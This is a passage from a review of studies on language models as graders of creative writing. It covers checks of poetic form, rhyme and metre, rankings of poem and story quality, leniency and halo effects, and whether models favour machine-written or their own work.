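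Almost all the rejected poems were meant to have 14 lines, the length of a sonnet. Each checker saw only 77 of those, so Gemma rejected more than half of them and Llama more than a quarter. The three checkers saw different poems, but the same model wrote them all from the same prompts, so it's unlikely that Gemma received seven times as many faulty ones as Erato. Most of the extra rejections were probably false alarms, even though the checkers had been told to count step by step.

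This is fairly good evidence that two small models rejected poems that followed the rules. It doesn't show that larger models do the same, or that a model would take off many marks when it miscounts. The poems with a syllable rule don't help on this point, because nearly all of them failed whichever checker was used.

### Rhyme and metre

*Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on rhyme. Two experts marked all the rhymes in 100 poems in each of seven European languages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 then listed the rhymes in the same poems, and so did RhymeTagger, a program that learns which sounds rhyme from word pairs that recur at the ends of lines.

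They measured agreement with the F1 score. If $TP$ is the number of rhymes that both sides found, $FN$ the number that the model missed and $FP$ the number that only the model listed, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

In English, the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.88, RhymeTagger's agreement with an expert was 0.86, and the three models scored between 0.57 and 0.67. Claude matched the experts' 0.86 in French, but no model scored above 0.54 in Slovene. RhymeTagger scored higher than all three models in every language. In Czech, German, French and Italian, it agreed with an expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

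The models missed some rhymes and found others that weren't there. They missed "praise" and "days", and "drawn" and "on", but grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone" together as rhymes, apparently because all four end in the letter *e*. In one poem only every second line rhymed, but a model treated the lines as rhyming couplets and paired "head" with "stallion".

A grader that missed rhymes would be harsh, and one that accepted false rhymes would be lenient. The F1 score combines these errors, so a model could score 0.67 either by finding half the rhymes and accepting no false ones, or by finding them all and accepting an equal number of false ones. The study is therefore strong evidence that these models were unreliable, but it doesn't establish whether they would mark too harshly or too leniently.

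Some of the misses also reflect different conventions about what counts as a rhyme. The experts disagreed about imperfect rhymes, such as "memory" and "amity", and about how far apart two rhyming lines may be. One French annotator linked lines that were 10 or even 20 apart, while the other never went beyond six. The models had instructions to ignore imperfect rhymes, which would lower their agreement with an annotator who accepted them.

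The Greek test was harder because the model had to name the exact type of rhyme, including the position of the stress. Claude 4.5 scored highest, at 54%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o from 8% to 50%, but didn't raise Claude 4.5's best score. Spelling caused some of the failures. In one setting, Claude 4.5 mistook *krínoi* ("lilies") and *krínei* ("judges"), which sound identical, for a repetition of the same word. Judging by the percentages, the test had only 26 items. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina also report 100% accuracy for their rule-based program, but this means little because the program supplied the correct answers for the test.

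Unlike the previous two studies, *Evaluation of Generated Poetry* (Mareček, Motalík Hodková and colleagues, 2025) used a model to mark poems. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 100 Czech poems from 0 to 10 for rhyme, metre and other qualities. Twenty were by human poets, twenty by GPT-4o-mini and sixty by versions of a model that the researchers had trained. A linguist also scored the rhymes, and a specialist in versification scored the metre.

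| Correlation with the human expert | Metre | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Dedicated program | 0.77 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o-mini seems to have marked form mostly by whether the poem made sense. Its scores for metre correlated at 0.78 with its scores for meaning, compared with 0.30 for the human scores. For rhyme, the correlations were 0.76 for the model and 0.14 for people. This looks like a strong halo effect, although the correlations don't adjust for real differences between the poems. Such an effect would make the model too harsh on a nonsense poem in perfect metre and too lenient on a sensible poem in broken metre. Limericks and nonsense verse would presumably be affected most, but Mareček and colleagues didn't test such poems separately.

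The model also analysed some poems verse by verse. It explained the theory of metre correctly but assigned mostly wrong labels.

### Broken Tang verse that models marked well

*Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025) compared models with experts on whole poems. It used six open-weight models of about 7 to 16 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GLM-4 9B, Mistral 7B, Baichuan2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The models wrote about 15,000 poems in Tang forms, and each model scored all of them from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including prosody (rhyme, tonal pattern and rhythm).

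Experts in classical Chinese literature scored 150 of the poems on the same five qualities, 50 each from Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma. The model graders had ranked these three models' poems highest and given them similar scores. The experts gave Qwen an average of 4.53 and the other two about 3.7. They gave Qwen's poems 4.46 for prosody and Gemma's only 1.72, although they rated Gemma's treatment of its themes highly (4.56). According to Ma and colleagues, the model graders failed to penalise Gemma's poems for breaking the rules of the form.

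Many of these faults had nothing to do with sound. Gemma often wrote quatrains with seven characters to a line when the prompt had asked for another form, such as regulated verse with five. One of its Chinese lines ended with the English word "blown". The grading prompt stated the required form, so a grader could have caught the first fault by counting characters and the second by noticing the English letters. Difficulty detecting tones from tokens can't explain why six models let these faults pass. It seems more likely that they responded to the theme and classical vocabulary and hardly checked the form, much as GPT-4o-mini did with the Czech poems.

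Across all 150 poems, the rank correlation between the experts' and the models' marks was 0.20 for prosody and 0.31 for theme. For Gemma's 50 poems alone, it was 0.62 for theme and −0.18 for prosody, which isn't distinguishable from zero with so few poems. This contrast is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than it looks, though Ma and colleagues treat it as proof. The experts' average prosody mark for Gemma's poems was 1.72, so most of the poems must have had low marks, which leaves little variation for any grader to match. That very low average is better evidence of a shared blind spot than the correlations are.

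The six models also agreed with one another more about prosody than about any other quality, but the marks they agreed on were wrong, so their agreement wasn't evidence of reliable criteria. Averaging their scores couldn't have corrected an error they shared, which is a general problem with panels of models.

The human marks also have a weakness, because the paper contradicts itself about who gave them. According to one passage, a single expert rated each poem. According to another, two professional scholars scored the sample, and according to an appendix, one of the authors and a collaborator scored it and settled their disagreements by discussion. If each poem had only one reader, nobody can calculate how reliable the marks were. That matters for the correlations, but much less for the finding about Gemma, since two readers would be unlikely to disagree about whether a Tang poem contains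 an English word.

A model's mark for general quality can't replace a check of the form either. *CCiV* (2026) tested models on *ci*, Chinese lyrics that follow set patterns of line length and tone. Qwen-max got 75% of the tones right and DeepSeek-R1 63%, according to a program that checked them. Yet three stronger graders (Kimi-K2, Doubao-seed-1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave DeepSeek-R1's poems 3.37 out of 5 for aesthetic quality and Qwen-max's 2.99. Those marks may well have been right, since a correct poem can be dull. But anyone who used them to judge the form would have put the two models in the wrong order.

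### English poems in seven forms

Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) made the fullest comparison for English in *POEMetric*. They collected 203 human poems from the past two centuries: 95 ballads, 71 sonnets, 12 villanelles, 9 ghazals, 7 sestinas, 6 limericks and 3 pantoums. Thirty models each wrote a poem to match the form and theme of every human poem, for a total of 6,090. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of 2025, graded all the poems without being told who wrote them. Seven experts, including professional poets and literary scholars, graded 58 of the poems, 13 of them by humans.

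The graders rated their agreement with statements such as "This is a good poem" from 1 to 5. Each cell below shows the experts' average first and Gemini's second. Li and colleagues give no form or theme marks for the human poems.

| Poems by | Form | Theme | Idiosyncrasy | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human poets | – | – | 4.08 / 3.95 | 3.46 / 4.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.88 / 3.74 | 4.13 / 4.99 | 2.50 / 1.83 | 2.25 / 2.93 |
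| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.50 / 3.14 | 3.90 / 4.98 | 2.90 / 2.17 | 2.40 / 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.10 / 4.26 | 4.40 / 4.99 | 2.70 / 1.79 | 2.10 / 3.11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.00 / 3.41 | 4.00 / 4.98 | 2.75 / 1.84 | 2.13 / 2.90 |
| GPT-4o | 3.50 / 3.70 | 4.00 / 4.95 | 2.75 / 1.87 | 1.88 / 2.97 |

Gemini didn't grade form more harshly than the experts overall. Its average score across the five models was 3.65, and theirs was 3.60. It gave lower scores than the experts to two models' poems and higher scores to three, but the differences were small, and the experts graded only about ten poems or fewer from each model, while Gemini graded all 203.

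Gemini gave much higher scores for theme than the experts did, with full marks for nearly every poem. (According to the paper's text, the experts gave the higher scores for theme, but its figure shows the opposite.) Gemini also scored overall quality higher, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. Of the qualities in the table, it scored clearly lower than the experts only on idiosyncrasy, or how far a poem shows its author's character. Its idiosyncrasy scores were about 0.8 points lower than the experts' for the models' poems and hardly any lower for the human ones.

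Li and colleagues had also tried GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in a pilot study, and both gave higher scores than Gemini. The experts' average for overall quality was 2.43, compared with 3.00 for Gemini, 3.69 for GPT-4o and 4.26 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also gave most poems nearly the same score, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.20, compared with 1.09 for the experts. Scores that were too high and too close together were thus much larger problems than harsh marking.

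These averages hide much disagreement over individual poems. Across all ten questions combined, the weighted kappa between Gemini and the experts was 0.361 and the rank correlation was 0.378. Li and colleagues call this strong agreement, which overstates it. They don't report how well the experts agreed with one another, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to Gemini.

A program also checked the poems' form. It looks up stress and sound in a pronouncing dictionary, and tests for repeated lines and end words where the form requires them. Where the prompt prescribed a metre or rhyme scheme, it fails any poem that matches less than 70% of the pattern. Only half of Gemini's own poems passed this test, yet Gemini gave its poems 4.26 out of 5 for form.

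Gemini's scale and the program's measure different things, so the gap between their scores doesn't show that Gemini was too lenient. A sonnet that matches 65% of its metre fails the program's test, but a reader might reasonably give it a 3 or a 4. The seven poetry experts gave the same model's poems 4.10, so by the program's standard they would also be too lenient.

The 203 human poems could have provided a direct test of whether Gemini marks form too harshly. Li and colleagues selected them from 1,309 poems using a program that checked metre and rhyme, so any low mark Gemini gave them for form would probably have been a false alarm. However, the published results don't include the marks for form.

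Such a test would also need less famous poems. Gemini recognised 80 of the 203, either by reciting the original or by identifying the poet's style, while the experts recognised one of their 13. A model that recognises a sonnet by Keats can give it full marks for form without checking its metre. The poems' reputation may also partly explain the high mark for overall quality. Memorisation is common in other collections too. When Walsh and colleagues gave GPT-4 a poem's title, author and first line, it reproduced part of the next five lines for 41% of the poems they tested. A model may therefore look more accurate about form on well-known verse than it would be on a student's poem.

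### Newer models and checks by program

*Neo-Classic* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model and the newest in any of these studies, on classical Chinese poetry. It scored 59% for checking rhymes and 55% for identifying parallel couplets, in which two lines match each other's grammar. Human experts scored 86% and 80%. Once a model had got past the formal rules, however, it was better than the experts at putting lines into a sensible order. So even the strongest model in that test was much weaker on form than on meaning.

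Models have improved a great deal since these studies, none of which covers the leading models of late 2026. Those models may make far fewer errors, particularly if they write out a scansion before marking or run a program to do the counting. The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is mixed, though, since it helped GPT-4o considerably in Greek but didn't help GPT-4o-mini in Czech.

Researchers who need to be sure that a poem follows a form generally check it with a program. In a study of Japanese haiku, *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) used a counting function to label poems with the regular pattern of 5, 7 and 5 morae (timing units close to syllables). Feedback from a program can also help models a lot when they write poems. In the Greek study, fewer than 4% of the poems had the required type of rhyme on the first attempt.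 When a program listed the errors and the models had up to 15 attempts, the share rose to 35% for Claude 4.5, 42% for GPT-4o and 73% for Claude 3.7.

Correcting a poem to meet one rule can break another. When Llama revised poems after Erato or a model checked their syllable counts, it often fixed a line by adding or replacing a word at the end, and the share of its lines that rhymed fell from 70% to 18%. Agirrezabal and Gonçalo Oliveira hadn't asked for rhyme, but a teacher who wanted both rhyme and correct syllable counts would need to check for each.

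Programs also raise false alarms. Erato miscounted about a quarter of lines. RhymeTagger did worse in Russian than in most of the other languages, partly because the software that transcribed the poems misplaced stresses, and in Slovene it missed distant rhymes because it searched only seven lines away. On the 20 Czech poems by human poets, its scores didn't correlate with the linguist's (−0.04). That may be because the sample was small and most of the poems rhymed well, but Mareček and colleagues advise against using their measures on human poetry at all. The Greek program rejected a rhyme for being richer than the type the prompt had asked for, which most readers wouldn't call a fault.

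For some kinds of verse, the program depends on language models. *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry* (2026) describes a program for Ottoman court poetry, whose metres are patterns of long and short syllables. It scanned 77.6% of lines entirely correctly when compared with reference scansions, but a group of language models had produced those references, and people checked only 200 lines by hand. If the models shared a bias about which lines are metrically correct, the test and any grader calibrated on it could have the same bias.

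For English, Czech and most of the other European languages in these studies, a program is still the better choice for counting syllables and finding rhymes, as long as it tolerates normal variation and a person checks the lines it flags. The program can't decide whether a departure from the rules is a fault. The Czech experts were reluctant to mark poems down for imperfect metre or rhyme, because poets have often broken the rules on purpose. A teacher who sets a sonnet as an exercise in metre may want every irregular line marked, while a magazine editor probably won't, so the grader's instructions need to specify which standard to apply.

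## Can models tell good creative writing from weak?

Models can often tell good creative writing from weak when they compare works side by side and the works differ widely in quality. They do much worse when the works are close in quality or when the models grade each work on its own. In several studies, models did little better than guessing.

### Ninety poems in small batches

The most favourable result is about poetry. In 2015, Carolyn Lamb, Daniel Brown and Charles Clarke collected 90 poems. Thirty came from *Poetry*, probably the most prestigious poetry magazine in English, thirty from smaller magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and thirty from the beginners' section of an online forum, where nobody had commented favourably on them.

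Lamb and colleagues asked non-experts to rate the poems, and most ratings tended to fall as the prestige of the venue rose. The rank correlation with prestige was −0.33 for quality, −0.35 for the poet's skill and −0.45 for enjoyment. The only positive correlation was for novelty, at 0.38, so these readers noticed that the magazine poems were unlike other poems.

Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, gave the same poems to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two leading models of early 2024. They drew 100 batches of 15 poems, five from each kind of venue, and shuffled each batch. The model had to score every poem in the batch from 1 to 5, using the whole scale, and rank them from best to worst. A poem earned 15 points for first place, 14 for second, and so on. Each poem appeared in about 17 batches, and its average points set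 its final rank among all 90.

When the prompt asked about quality, Claude 3 Opus's final list had a rank correlation of 0.87 with venue. To calculate this, Sawicki and colleagues replaced each poem in the list by its tier (1, 2 or 3) and compared the result with a perfectly sorted list. With 30 poems in each tier, the formula reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{120}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference in tier between the two lists at position $i$. A correlation of 0.87 means that the squared differences add up to 16, so at most 16 of the 90 poems were in the wrong third of the list.

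The result depended heavily on how the model saw the poems:

| How the model saw the poems | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, sorted into three classes | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| All 90 together, averaged over ten shuffles | 0.57 | – |
| Batches of 15, using the 1–5 scores | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Batches of 15, using places in the list | 0.87 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o usually failed to return a complete list of 90. Averaging over many readings doesn't explain the gain from small batches, because Sawicki and colleagues also averaged the lists of 90. The 1–5 scores worked nearly as well as the places in the list, so ranking wasn't strictly necessary. The models seem to have needed a manageable number of other poems for comparison. When given one poem at a time, they tended to put it in the middle class, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 put 58 of the 90 poems there and none in the lowest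 class.

### What the poems can and can't prove

Where a poem was published is only a proxy for its quality. Sawicki and colleagues defend the proxy by comparing poems to research papers, which people generally expect to be better in prestigious journals. But editors also choose poems that suit their magazine, and a model could do well by recognising what magazine verse looks like. The non-experts' ratings may also reflect a real difference in taste, not just a failure to see quality.

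If a batch were sorted perfectly by venue, the *Poetry* poems would average 13 points, the small-magazine poems 8 and the forum poems 3. Claude 3 Opus gave them averages of 11.65, 9.06 and 3.33. It therefore separated the forum poems from the rest almost without error, but was much less accurate at telling the *Poetry* poems from the small-magazine poems, which is the kind of decision a magazine editor mostly has to make.

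The models' training data may also have included some of the poems, all of which were at least nine years old. The prompt asked for a list of authors and titles, so the input apparently included the poets' names. Reputation could therefore have raised some of the marks, as it may have done in *POEMetric*, though these poems were less famous. A test with unpublished poems and no names would show whether it did.

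Each batch also contained exactly five poems from each kind of venue, so a poem's rank in one batch could be compared with its rank in another. Someone judging a real competition couldn't balance batches this way without already knowing which poems were good.

The models' marks for separate qualities also show a strong halo effect, in which poems that score high on one quality score high on others too. One prompt asked how innovative each poem was, meaning unlike other poems, and another asked how similar it was to other poems, so a high score on one should mean a low score on the other. But Claude 3 Opus gave the *Poetry* poems an average of 10.83 points for innovativeness and 11.22 for similarity, and the forum poems 4.26 and 4.13. GPT-4o did much the same. The non-experts made the distinction better, rating the *Poetry* poems as more novel and less typical. The models' overall ranking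 may be useful, but a poet would learn very little from these scores about whether a poem was original.

### Stories that readers voted for

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection of fiction, taken from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and a separate training set has 43,827 pairs of older stories.

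Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues tried to remove the most obvious distortions. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the later story won, so that the winner hadn't had longer to collect votes. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

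Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate general-purpose model. It chose the winner 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other commercial models scored about 70%, and small open-weight models scored 56% to 60%. Fein and colleagues also trained small *reward models*, which learn to predict which of two texts people will prefer. The best had only 8 billion parameters and reached 78%. Training a model to write out its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

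These are respectable figures, and famous names can't explain them. But the standard is what readers on one forum enjoyed. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. In one very short winning story, a singer bowing to thunderous applause turns out to be in the shower. A literary magazine's editors might choose quite differently. Fein and colleagues did find that features such as introspection and emotional resonance helped predict the votes, but a simple model built on such features was right only 61% of the time.

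Part of the trained model's advantage may also come from having learned the forum's taste. To test it on new material, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. When 46 crowdworkers compared the stories that the trained model had ranked best and worst for each prompt, they preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. The best of 64 stories should be easy to tell from the worst, so either the model's judgment didn't carry over well to machine-written stories, or the stories hardly differed in ways that these readers cared about.

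### When the differences are narrow

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a harder test that removes many of the easy cues. The test has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, including fiction, poems, scripts and advertising copy, all written by language models. A filter first removed texts that had serious grammatical or factual errors or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

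Fourteen general-purpose models chose the better text only 53.9% of the time on average. The best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% in English. Models with built-in reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus, were no more accurate than those without it.

Careless human marking can't fully explain this, because one small reward model that reasons before it chooses agreed with the annotators 81.8% of the time in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Their choices must therefore have followed some pattern that a model can detect, though it may not be creativity. The pairs were supposed to be matched for length, but in English the lengths of the winning texts varied about three times as much as those of the losing texts, so length may still have helped the model pick the winner. Two similar reward models scored only 57% and 63% in English, so the result doesn't show that reasoning reward models in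 general do this task well.

Newer models have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 526 examples from this collection, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 chose the better text 53% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58%, and Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1 59%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller and older model, did better than all four, scoring 64% when it reasoned first. Giving the models a rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57% but barely changed the others' scores. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, but the results give little reason to expect general progress alone to make models reliable at this task.

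Advertising ideas are an even closer contest. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, had 16 models write short marketing ideas for 100 brands. The three authors work for Springboards.ai, an AI company, and recruited 678 people from advertising and marketing to choose between pairs of ideas, 11,012 times in all. From these choices they gave each model a strength $\theta$, defined so that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

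$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The best and worst models were 0.45 apart, so the professionals would choose the best model's idea over the worst model's only 61% of the time.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs, each with three prompts. The rank correlations between their orderings of the 16 models and the professionals' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63. Bhat and colleagues conclude that a model can serve as a coarse filter for ideas but can't replace expert review.

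That may be true, but the human rankings were also unstable, which weakens this evidence for it. Each of the 16 models took part in about 1,380 comparisons, or about 460 for each of the three types of idea. With that many votes, 16 equally good models would still spread over about 0.3 on this scale by chance. Bhat and colleagues report that the gap for a single type of idea was seldom larger than that, so the rankings that the model graders failed to match may have been mostly noise.

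The marketing study covered so narrow a range of quality that its correlations can't be compared directly with the 0.87 for poems. The same problem may affect results for stories written only by people. For such stories, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.01 between human and model marks for surprise.

### When each work gets its own mark

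A model can also agree poorly with people because it uses the scale differently, even when it ranks the work in roughly the right order. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark 300 film plots, half by human writers and half by language models. A plot counted as creative if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Three of the 150 human plots met that standard, and none of the machine-written ones did.

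This looks like extreme harshness, of the kind people suspect in the marking of strict verse, but the model still tended to prefer the human plots, giving them an average score of 2.69, compared with 2.02 for the machine-written ones. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen human plot would score higher than a randomly chosen machine-written one about 76% of the time. In a separate check with 100 pairs, people found the human plot more creative in 88. The model was somewhat worse than people at telling the two groups apart, but far better than the 2% suggests. A pass mark halfway between the two averages would have sorted about 70% of the plots correctly, compared with 51% for the pass mark of 4.

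It isn't clear that the low marks were wrong. Lu and colleagues labelled every human plot creative and every machine-written plot uncreative. Their annotators confirmed that the human plots were usually the more creative of a pair, but no person marked the plots out of 5. A plot can be more original than a machine's and still not meet the rubric's description of a 4 for originality, "refreshingly different with clever elements". The prompt's wording also affected how harsh the marks were. When Lu and colleagues tried a simpler prompt with criteria for novelty, the scores often bunched in the middle and upper part of the scale.

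Models can be too generous as well. In *Poller*, Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected 40 unpublished modern Chinese poems from five professional poets. GPT-4-Turbo interpreted each poem under eight headings, such as imagery, rhythm and emotion. The poets marked the interpretations of their own poems for correctness, from 0 to 100. Four models then marked the same interpretations, which the prompt described as a reader's.

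| Marked by | Average mark |
|---|---|
| The poets | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 87.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.5 |

Every model gave higher average marks than the poets under every heading. GPT-4-Turbo gave the highest marks, perhaps because it was marking its own work. Qwen2.5-Turbo's marks were closest to the poets', but its average was exactly 90.00 under five of the eight headings, so it may have given nearly every interpretation the same mark.

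Wang and colleagues reduced the inflation by having the model play the poet. The prompt described the poet's life, views on poetry and critical reception, and told the model to state its role before marking. The average error fell from 14.4 points to 6.1 for GPT-4-Turbo, and to between 6.4 and 6.7 for the other models. Without the instruction to state the role, the same description led Qwen2.5-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give higher marks than before.

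These errors are differences between average marks, though, not errors on individual interpretations. A grader that gave every interpretation 79 without reading it would have an average error of only about 1 point. So the experiment shows that models were lenient and that a prompt can make them less so, but not that any of them could tell a good interpretation from a bad one. The models were also grading commentary on poems, not the poems themselves.

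### From yes-or-no tests to comparison with a good story

Models do well when a question about a story has a fairly clear answer. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a model labelled 100 stories for traits such as genre, tone, completeness and whether they followed their prompts. The model agreed with the people 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

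In 2024, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance tests, which psychologists use to measure creative thinking, into 14 yes-or-no questions about a finished story. The questions cover fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Experts used them to assess 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and stories with the same plots by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3.

On these tests, marks from models of that generation had close to zero correlation with the experts' marks. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) points out that the experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.41 overall and between 0.27 and 0.66 on individual tests. That disagreement would lower the correlations, but not to zero. A narrow range of quality is also an unlikely explanation, because the stories ranged from professional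 fiction to early chatbot output.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, got better results from the same tests by giving the model a good story for comparison. For each test, the model compares the new story with the *New Yorker* story that supplied its plot, on a scale from −2 (significantly worse) to +2 (significantly better). It does this twice, with the order of the stories reversed. If $L_j^{+}$ is the rating of the new story against the original on test $j$, and $L_j^{-}$ is the rating of the original against the new story, the new story's mark is

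$$\text{mark} = \sum_{j=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}\left[L_j^{+} - L_j^{-} \ge -2\right]$$

Each bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it isn't. A story therefore passes a test if, on average, it is at most slightly worse than the original.

With Claude 3.5 as the grader, the average rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.14 to 0.49, and the share of pairs in the right order rose from 64% to 75%. GPT-4o's correlation rose less, from 0.16 to 0.38. Li and colleagues chose the threshold of −2 because it worked best on these same stories, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. But the method also helped on a second collection without further tuning, where Qwen2 72B put 78% of pairs in the right order, up from 72%. No professional stories were available for that collection, so the method used stories by GPT-4 as the standard.

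This fits the experiment with poems, in which including other works in the prompt also helped. But if every student's story is far worse than the *New Yorker* reference story, they will all fail every test and get the same mark. Li and colleagues found that the method separates stories best when the reference is good but reasonably close to them in quality.

### Experts, the public and single phrases

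Claude 3 Opus agreed with poetry editors far better than the non-expert readers did. Some models also sided with experts over the crowd on summaries, a pattern that *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found for every quality except fluency. One plausible reason is that models pick up editors' standards from the published writing and criticism they learn from. But expertise can't explain all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the votes of ordinary Reddit users fairly well, and models did badly at matching the judgments of the trained annotators in *Beyond Correctness*. The studies also differ in the kind of writing, the range of quality and the method of marking all at once, so nobody can yet say how much each matters.

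*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines where models and expert readers disagree about single phrases. In the study, 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction, some from *The New Yorker* and some by language models. They made 8,618 judgments about whether a phrase was novel, whether it made sense by itself and whether it fitted its context. One phrase that didn't fit its context, written by GPT-5, described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

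Saakyan and colleagues then asked models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to find the phrases that the writers had marked. Their F1 scores, out of 100, were around 40 for novel phrases but below 20 for phrases that didn't fit. Random selection scored 9.6 and 2.3 respectively. The models were better at finding striking language than at noticing when it had gone wrong. This is a serious weakness in a grader of creative writing, because the grader could reward an overwrought metaphor for novelty without penalizing it for being absurd.

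However, the writers' own agreement on which phrases were novel or didn't fit was barely above chance, so no grader could have matched them all closely. They marked only about 7% of phrases as novel and 8% as not fitting. Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty and 0.72 for fit, but their version of kappa doesn't account for how rare a label is. Writers who marked 7% and 8% of phrases at random would have scored about 0.74 and 0.71.

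Even so, the models' choices of phrases had some value when added up over a passage. Saakyan and colleagues took 450 comparisons in which expert writers had chosen between two imitations of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a model. The experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 had found more novel phrases for its length, though GPT-5 may partly have been detecting which passage a person wrote. The number of ill-fitting phrases GPT-5 found was unrelated to the experts' choices. In a similar number of comparisons by the public, however, people tended to reject the passage with more of them. GPT-5's judgment of which phrases don't fit may therefore be closer to an ordinary reader's than to a professional writer's.

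## Do models favour machine-written work?

Model graders favour machine-written work in some studies but not in others. In two studies they gave machine-written stories higher marks than stories by amateur writers, but in *POEMetric* Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred human poems to poems by models, including its own. There is better evidence that many models favour their own work, or work by closely related models, though some do the opposite.

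### Three claims and how to test them

The claim that models favour machine-written work can mean three things. A model may favour its own work, which researchers call *self-preference*. It may favour work by any language model over work by people. Or it may favour a style that models use more often than people do, such as smooth and elaborate prose, in which case a person who wrote in that style would benefit too.

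Testing for self-preference requires several models to mark one another's work as well as their own, as the six models did with Tang poems. GPT-4-Turbo's high marks for its own interpretations of Chinese poems don't prove self-preference, because it marked no one else's and may just have been lenient. Testing for a preference for machine-written work in general requires the grader to mark work by people and by other models. Testing for a preference for a style requires researchers to vary the style while keeping the author or the content the same, or to remove style from the work.

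A higher mark is a bias only if the work isn't better. Let $g_M$ and $g_H$ be the average marks that a model grader gives to machine-written and human-written work, and $p_M$ and $p_H$ the average marks that people give to the same work. The grader's excess preference for machines is then

$$(g_M - g_H) - (p_M - p_H)$$

The first bracket removes general leniency, because a grader that adds a point to everything raises both averages equally. Subtracting the second bracket removes the difference in quality, at least as people judge it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes a similar correction for self-preference by comparing a model's marks for its own answers with "gold" judgements of those answers.

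In *POEMetric*, Gemini scored the human poems 1.0 to 1.3 points above those of the five models that the experts also graded, while the experts scored them 1.1 to 1.6 points above. Relative to the experts, Gemini therefore favoured the machine poems by only about 0.1 points on average, and its own poems by 0.25. But Gemini recognised many of the human poems and may have scored them higher because they were famous, which would hide a stronger preference for machine-written work.

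### Two hundred stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared 100 human stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts with 100 machine-written ones, 20 each by Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers outside universities, gave 441 sets of ratings, about two per story. They scored 11 qualities from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written each story. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, scored the same qualities one at a time so that one score couldn't influence the next.

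The table gives five of the 11 qualities, with the average for human stories first and for machine stories second.

| Quality | Marked by people | Marked by Llama | Excess preference for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 / 3.18 | 4.20 / 4.90 | +0.55 |
| Fluency | 3.44 / 3.63 | 4.43 / 5.00 | +0.38 |
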